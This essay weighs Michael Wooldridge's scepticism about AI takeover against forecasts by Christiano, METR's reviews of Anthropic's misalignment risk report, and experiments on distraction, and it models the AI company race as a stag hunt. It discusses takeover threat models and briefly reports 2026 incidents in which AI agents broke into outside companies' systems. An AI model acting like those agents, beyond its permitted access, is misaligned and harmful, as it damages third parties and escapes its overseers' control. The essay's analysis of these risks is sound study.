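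Epoch AI and METR are measuring different things, so both could be right. AI can speed up a laboratory's staff without being able to replace them, much as a faster computer does. Wooldridge is therefore right that the runaway has not happened, and Epoch AI's result suggests that models could not have sustained one alone in October. But "deeply implausible" is too strong for late 2026. People and AI together are already improving AI faster than people did before, and the companies doing it treat the next step as a practical danger. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". AI companies have commercial reasons to make their technology sound powerful, but Kaplan was discussing limits on Anthropic's own work.

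### A tiny chance of a vast harm

When Bi asked why so many people worry about existential risk, Wooldridge explained their reasoning without endorsing it. He said most people accept that a takeover is "not tremendously plausible", but it would be the worst thing ever to happen. When they multiply even a low probability by a harm that large, the result seems big enough to warrant attention.

Ranking risks by expected deaths can justify almost any priority, depending on the probability one starts with. If AI has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 800,000 deaths, eighty times that of a harm certain to kill 10,000, so the AI risk should come first. If the chance is one in ten million, the expected toll falls to 800 and the certain harm should come first. Nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart for an event that has never happened.

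This is a good objection to basing a whole policy on the multiplication. It is weaker against the more modest principle behind the title of *Big bang, low bar*, an article on assessing extreme risks. The principle is that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it needs to be before people take it seriously. People can accept this without putting the remote danger above everything else.

The people who worry most do not think the probability is tiny. Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by announcing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals decide what happens on Earth and people can no longer stop them, and he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. He puts the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI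 board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also told Patel that, unless development slows down, there was a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. If the two figures rest on the same assumptions, they imply a roughly 30% chance that such a superintelligence, if built within the year, would take over in that time.

Christiano is at the worried end of the field, but others also give the danger a substantial probability. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent put a 5% probability on human-level AI leading to an outcome such as human extinction. These estimates are judgements, unsupported by any record of successful takeover forecasts, but Wooldridge's description still does not fit them. People can take a 10% chance of disaster seriously without expected-value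 arithmetic, just as they would move out of a building that had a one-in-ten chance of collapsing this year. To rebut Christiano, Wooldridge would have to argue that the evidence supports a probability far below 10%.

Some of that evidence supports him, at least for the models of mid-2026. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed, on METR's behalf, Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its success in training the models to behave, and they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and relied only on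 Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

METR was judging existing models and Christiano was forecasting future ones, so their views are compatible. If the models are safe mainly because they are not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, that protection weakens with each more capable model. METR reached a similar position on AI research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Wooldridge's confidence is reasonable about those models, but much harder to defend over the three years that Christiano has in mind.

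### Frankenstein

Wooldridge also thinks the story is popular because it touches something primal. A parent's worst nightmare is to create and nurture a child that turns on them, which is also the plot of Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. Bi compared believers in existential risk to Christians who expected the end of the world, and Wooldridge broadly agreed.

They may both be right about the psychology, but that has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. A story can spread because it is frightening and still be true. People told resonant stories about plague for centuries, and plague really did kill people. Bi made this point when he said that the religious appeal of a belief does not show it to be false. The same reasoning applies to the belief that a new technology is under control, which is comforting but not therefore false.

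The Frankenstein account can reduce the weight given to popular opinion. If people would believe in an AI takeover whether or not the danger were real, the fact that many believe in it is poor evidence that the danger is real. The account does not weaken the results of Anthropic's experiments or METR's measurements.

### Distraction

Wooldridge's most practical complaint is that existential risk tends to "suck all the oxygen out of the room", a phrase he credits to a colleague. He told Evans there was a danger "that nothing else ever gets discussed", while AI was already causing harm that needed regulation. The argument assumes that attention is limited, that existential risk takes a large share of it, and that more deserving problems get less as a result.

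The last assumption depends on the arguments above. Time spent worrying about a takeover is largely wasted if one is implausible, but not if Christiano is anywhere near right. The complaint about distraction is therefore not a separate reason to think the risk is small. Many others made the same complaint after two open letters about AI's dangers in the spring of 2023. *Big bang, low bar* responds to one example, a *Nature* editorial that said "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

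Hoes and Gilardi tested whether such stories crowd out concern about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 people split equally between Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

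The alarming items raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points on the same measure in the first experiment and by a smaller amount in the third that could easily have been chance. If the items had distracted people from immediate harms, that concern should have fallen.

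One result did favour Wooldridge. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The third experiment, which was larger, repeated the question and found a small difference in the opposite direction that was indistinguishable from zero. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever items they read. On balance, the experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or misinformation.

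Wooldridge's worry was slightly different, however. Readers can worry about two things at once, but a newspaper has one front page, a minister has limited hours, and a research funder who pays for one project has less money for the next. The experiments could not detect this kind of competition because they gave people extra headlines without making them give up any others. They also do not show what happens after months of such coverage. Hoes was careful about this, telling the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

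In their interview, Bi suggested to Wooldridge that existential risk already takes the dominant share of funding and talent, but gave no figure. Wooldridge thought by then that the debate had calmed down a little and was more about actual risks, which suggests that any crowding out in 2023 was at least partly temporary. A proper test would compare government and funder spending on present harms, and the parliamentary time given to them, before and after the spring of 2023.

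## The harms he puts first and the race between companies

### Harms that need no takeover

Most of the harms that worry Wooldridge are things people could already do with AI. For example, he told the Guardian in August 2023 that AI built into a business could end up monitoring every email, giving staff continual feedback and perhaps deciding who gets fired (summarised in CapeTowner's *Artificial Intelligence could be turned into bosses from hell*, 2023). Prototypes of such tools already existed, and he found them "very, very disturbing".

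An AI boss of this kind would not be misaligned, because it would be doing what the employer bought it to do. The employer and the staff want different things, and only the employer chooses the software. Making AI more obedient would therefore not help the staff, but employment law might, for example by giving them the right to have a person review a dismissal.

He also warned the Guardian in 2023 about political disinformation tailored to particular voters. Propagandists have long told different groups different stories, but they had to pay people to write each one. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) quotes evidence from Lyric Jain, who runs the counter-disinformation company Logically. Jain estimated that Russia's campaign against the 2016 US election cost at least $10 million, and that a private individual could now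 generate comparable material for $1,000. The comparison is a little unfair, since the first figure is for a whole campaign and the second only for the material. Getting false stories to voters and convincing them may not have become much cheaper.

Bias was another of his subjects. The Royal Institution announced in *The truth about Artificial Intelligence to be revealed in CHRISTMAS LECTURES* that he would discuss "machines adopting human prejudices". If a company trains a model on past hiring decisions in which managers passed over women, the model will probably learn to do the same, though nobody told it to. The Lords committee saw similar dangers in credit scoring and policing, and warned that AI could harm patients from minority groups by systematically misdiagnosing them.

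In 2023 Wooldridge also listed bad medical advice among the harms. Some leading models still often guess when they lack the answer, which could be dangerous for somebody using a chatbot to decide whether to see a doctor.

AI can cause these harms without having ambitions of its own, so people can take them seriously whatever they think about an AI takeover. The harms are also easier to study, because researchers can count rejected applicants and misdiagnosed patients. That is a good reason to regulate them sooner, but it does not show that they are worse than a takeover would be.

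### The Hindenburg warning

In February 2026 Wooldridge gave the Guardian a more dramatic warning, citing the Hindenburg, the German airship that caught fire while landing in New Jersey in 1937. The disaster "destroyed global interest in airships", he said, and a similar moment was "a real risk for AI" (quoted by Landymore, in *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*).

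Wooldridge uses the analogy to claim that one spectacular failure could turn the public against AI in general, including the parts that work well. He suggested a deadly software update for self-driving cars, or a bad decision by an AI that brings down a major company. RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026) adds an AI-driven breach of airline systems, and reports that he expects something of this sort to happen. The car example is a good one because a manufacturer can send the same update to a whole fleet, so a single mistake could cause many crashes on the same day.

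He says "unbearable" commercial pressure has led companies to release a promising technology before anyone has tested it as rigorously as he would like. According to Landymore, Wooldridge is most concerned about chatbots that are already widely used despite weak safeguards. He objects to companies giving them human-like personalities because he sees them as "just glorified spreadsheets". He would prefer them to sound like the computer in an early *Star Trek* episode, which answered a question with "insufficient data".

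Landymore connects this with users who have become delusional after long conversations with chatbots, and cites OpenAI's admission that more than half a million people a week had conversations that showed signs of psychosis. The figure is alarming, but it does not show how many of those people would have been ill anyway.

The comparison with airships is imperfect because AI does thousands of jobs rather than one, and someone who stopped trusting driverless cars might happily go on using a translation app. But many AI products now depend on a few similar language models. If a disaster exposed a weakness common to all of them, as hydrogen was to airships like the Hindenburg, people could lose confidence in many uses of AI.

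The closest events so far to his airline scenario are the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. The incidents disturbed specialists. AIhub (2026), a website where AI researchers discuss their field, asked a panel that November whether "rogue" was a fair word for such agents. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University thought that in some sense it was, and compared the agents to a program that damages a computer's files before anyone can stop it.

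The public has not abandoned AI, however, and people can evidently keep using a technology they distrust. OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing new models that autumn, and people kept riding in Waymo's driverless cars. Many people were uneasy about AI before most of these incidents. In February 2026, 63% of Americans told the pollster Pew that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% that it was advancing too slowly, according to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher.

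This is only weak evidence against Wooldridge. Nobody filmed the break-ins, and as far as is known they killed no one, so they were not the sort of event he had in mind. A better test would be whether people went back to AI after an accident that killed many people in public view. He also gave no date, so his prediction could remain unsettled for years.

### Why companies race

Commercial pressure also worries people who fear much worse outcomes. In the week of Wooldridge's warning, Stuart Russell, who had contributed to the Christmas Lectures, said that technology executives were playing "Russian roulette" in a race that could end in human extinction (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*).

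Wooldridge explains the race with game theory. His book *Life Lessons from Game Theory* came out on 21 May 2026 and has 21 lessons, with examples including overfishing in the Atlantic and the Cuban Missile Crisis, according to LoveReading's *Life Lessons from Game Theory*. The book is fairly hopeful. Hertford College's *Life Lessons from Game Theory* explains that game theory also shows what makes cooperation possible, though people often mistake it for a science of conflict and greed.

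The day before publication, the Guardian ran an interview in which Wooldridge discussed why some leaders of AI companies build a technology they say they fear. He said each expects a rival to build it if they don't.

The usual model for such a race between companies is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by defecting, though all would be better off if they all cooperated. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, from the think tank RAND, applies the model to AI.

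Suppose two companies can each race or hold back for safety, with made-up scores for the results. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2, because they spend more and test less. If only one races, it captures the market and gets 4, while the other gets 1.

If its rival holds back, a company gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, the company gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so both companies race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back. This can happen even if sensible people who understand the problem run both companies.

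### When racing could be catastrophic

Now suppose that racing might cause a disaster that would hurt both companies, whichever of them was responsible. Let L be the expected loss to each company, which is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the damage it would do. Both companies lose L whenever at least one of them races. Each company's payoffs are then:

| The company's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
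|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 − L |
| Race | 4 − L | 2 − L |

If the rival races, racing is still better by 1, since the company suffers L either way. But if the rival holds back, racing yields less than the 3 from holding back once L is above 1. With L at 2, for example, a lone racer gets 2. Holding back is then the best reply to a rival who holds back, so an agreement to do so could last without enforcement. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone.

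Both companies racing is also stable, so whether they hold back depends largely on trust. Holding back leaves a company worse off by 1 if the rival races, and better off by L − 1 if the rival holds back too. If the company thinks the rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is better on average when p × L is more than 1. The companies therefore need less trust in each other when the expected disaster is worse. With L at 2, p must be above one half, while with L at 10 it need only be above one in ten.

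*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* applies this reasoning to an existential catastrophe. If the catastrophe would be nine times as bad for a company's leaders as winning would be good, racing against a rival who holds back stops being worthwhile once the chance of disaster passes 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. A commenter on the post objected that superintelligence might let leaders live more or less for ever, so they may value winning far more than this assumes, which would raise the threshold.

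Wooldridge thinks a takeover is implausible, so he would presumably put its probability below both thresholds. He can still worry about the race, because even if L is zero, the companies end up worse off than if they had cooperated, and poorly tested products still reach the public. L can also come from disasters that don't threaten extinction. A Hindenburg-style accident would hurt careful AI companies as well as the careless one, so on his own account L is more than zero, though perhaps not more than 1.

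But he cannot keep the race entirely separate from the debate about existential risk. If company leaders believe that a takeover is reasonably likely, L may be high enough to make an agreement possible. Persuading them that the danger is fanciful would remove one of their reasons to hold back. Wooldridge may well be right about the danger, but his scepticism could make the race harder to stop.

His explanation of the companies' behaviour also fits the stag hunt better than the prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would race even if it were certain its rivals would hold back, so its expectations about them make no difference. In the game modelled here, those expectations matter only when L is above 1. If executives are sincere in saying that they build AI only because a rival otherwise would, they lack a reason to trust the rival, but if they would race anyway, they are using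 the rival as an excuse.

Two of Wooldridge's colleagues at Oxford, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), argue in *Expert Comment* that when companies warn, sincerely or not, of existential risks from their own technology, the public should demand more from them than promises of economic growth.

The model leaves out harm to anyone but the companies, because L counts only their losses. If software unfairly gets someone fired, that person bears the loss unless the law makes a company pay. The harms Wooldridge puts first therefore do little by themselves to slow the race. The model also has only two companies, and real competition may be worse. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from the University of Chicago, describes a model in which adding firms makes the race riskier as they try to outpace one another. It also reports that a firm can sometimes benefit from committing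 itself to slower and safer development, if its rivals believe the commitment.

### Advising the House of Lords

Wooldridge has had some opportunity to influence policy. He gave evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on AI, according to a speaker's biography from Thinking Digital. The Royal Academy of Engineering lists him as an expert adviser to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which advises the government in crises. His most substantial role was specialist adviser to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee for its inquiry into large language models. The committee heard 41 expert witnesses and published its findings on 2 February 2024.

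The committee concluded that concerns about existential risk were "exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". It thought such risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within ten. It treated catastrophic risks, meaning more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions in damage, separately. It considered these unlikely within three years but could not rule them out, and was troubled that there were no agreed warning signs. It wanted faster action on cyberattacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation, and better safeguards against bias.

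These conclusions sound a lot like Wooldridge, including the complaint about distraction, but the committee's 13 members were responsible for them, and he mainly gave technical advice. Tina Stowell, who chaired the committee, thanked him for his work when she opened a debate on the findings that November, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). She had strong views of her own, and had warned against missing opportunities out of caution about "far-off and improbable risks", as quoted in Burges Salmon's *Large language models and generative AI*. There is no evidence that Wooldridge wrote the passage on existential risk or pressed for it.

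He also had a potential conflict of interest, because he was still directing foundational AI at the Turing, which gave evidence to the inquiry. He declared the post and agreed that, during the inquiry, he would not pass on information about it or try to influence policy on its main topics. These precautions were sensible, since the Turing wanted Britain to have a "sovereign" capability in large models and the committee went on to recommend that the government explore one.

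The committee's three-year forecast about existential risk runs to February 2027 and has held so far. Its forecasts relied partly on Russell, who told the inquiry that language models could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, which he thought an AI would need to overcome human resistance. The committee also cited research suggesting that AI agents could not yet move around the internet semi-autonomously and carry out sophisticated attacks. The agents behind the break-ins of 2026 have weakened both points, so the ten-year forecast, which runs to 2034, is much less secure than it looked.

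People who disagree about extinction can still agree on quite a lot of policy. The committee dismissed existential risk but wanted fairly tough regulation. It said relying on voluntary agreements with AI companies in the long term was "naïve". It recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, with powers to stop a release or order a recall. It also recommended accredited standards for audits, which it said must not become tick-box exercises.

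### Outside auditors

The United States has since tried a voluntary approach. In December 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). These steps carry out commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September.

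In a stag hunt, auditors could help a great deal, because a company that can see its rivals keeping their promises has more reason to keep its own. In a prisoner's dilemma, trust is not enough, and there has to be a penalty for racing. A fine of 1.5 would be large enough in the example without L. A lone racer would get 2.5 instead of the 3 it could have had by holding back, and a company facing a rival that races would get 0.5 by racing too, against 1 by holding back. Breaking a voluntary commitment brings no fine, though a company that did so might lose customers or provoke regulators.

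It is too early to know how well the auditors will work. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so auditors hired by the deadline may have little to measure a company against at first. A company with excellent controls could also still develop AI as fast as it can. All six companies are American, so if one of them is racing mainly because it fears a Chinese competitor, audits of the other five will not give it much reason to slow down.
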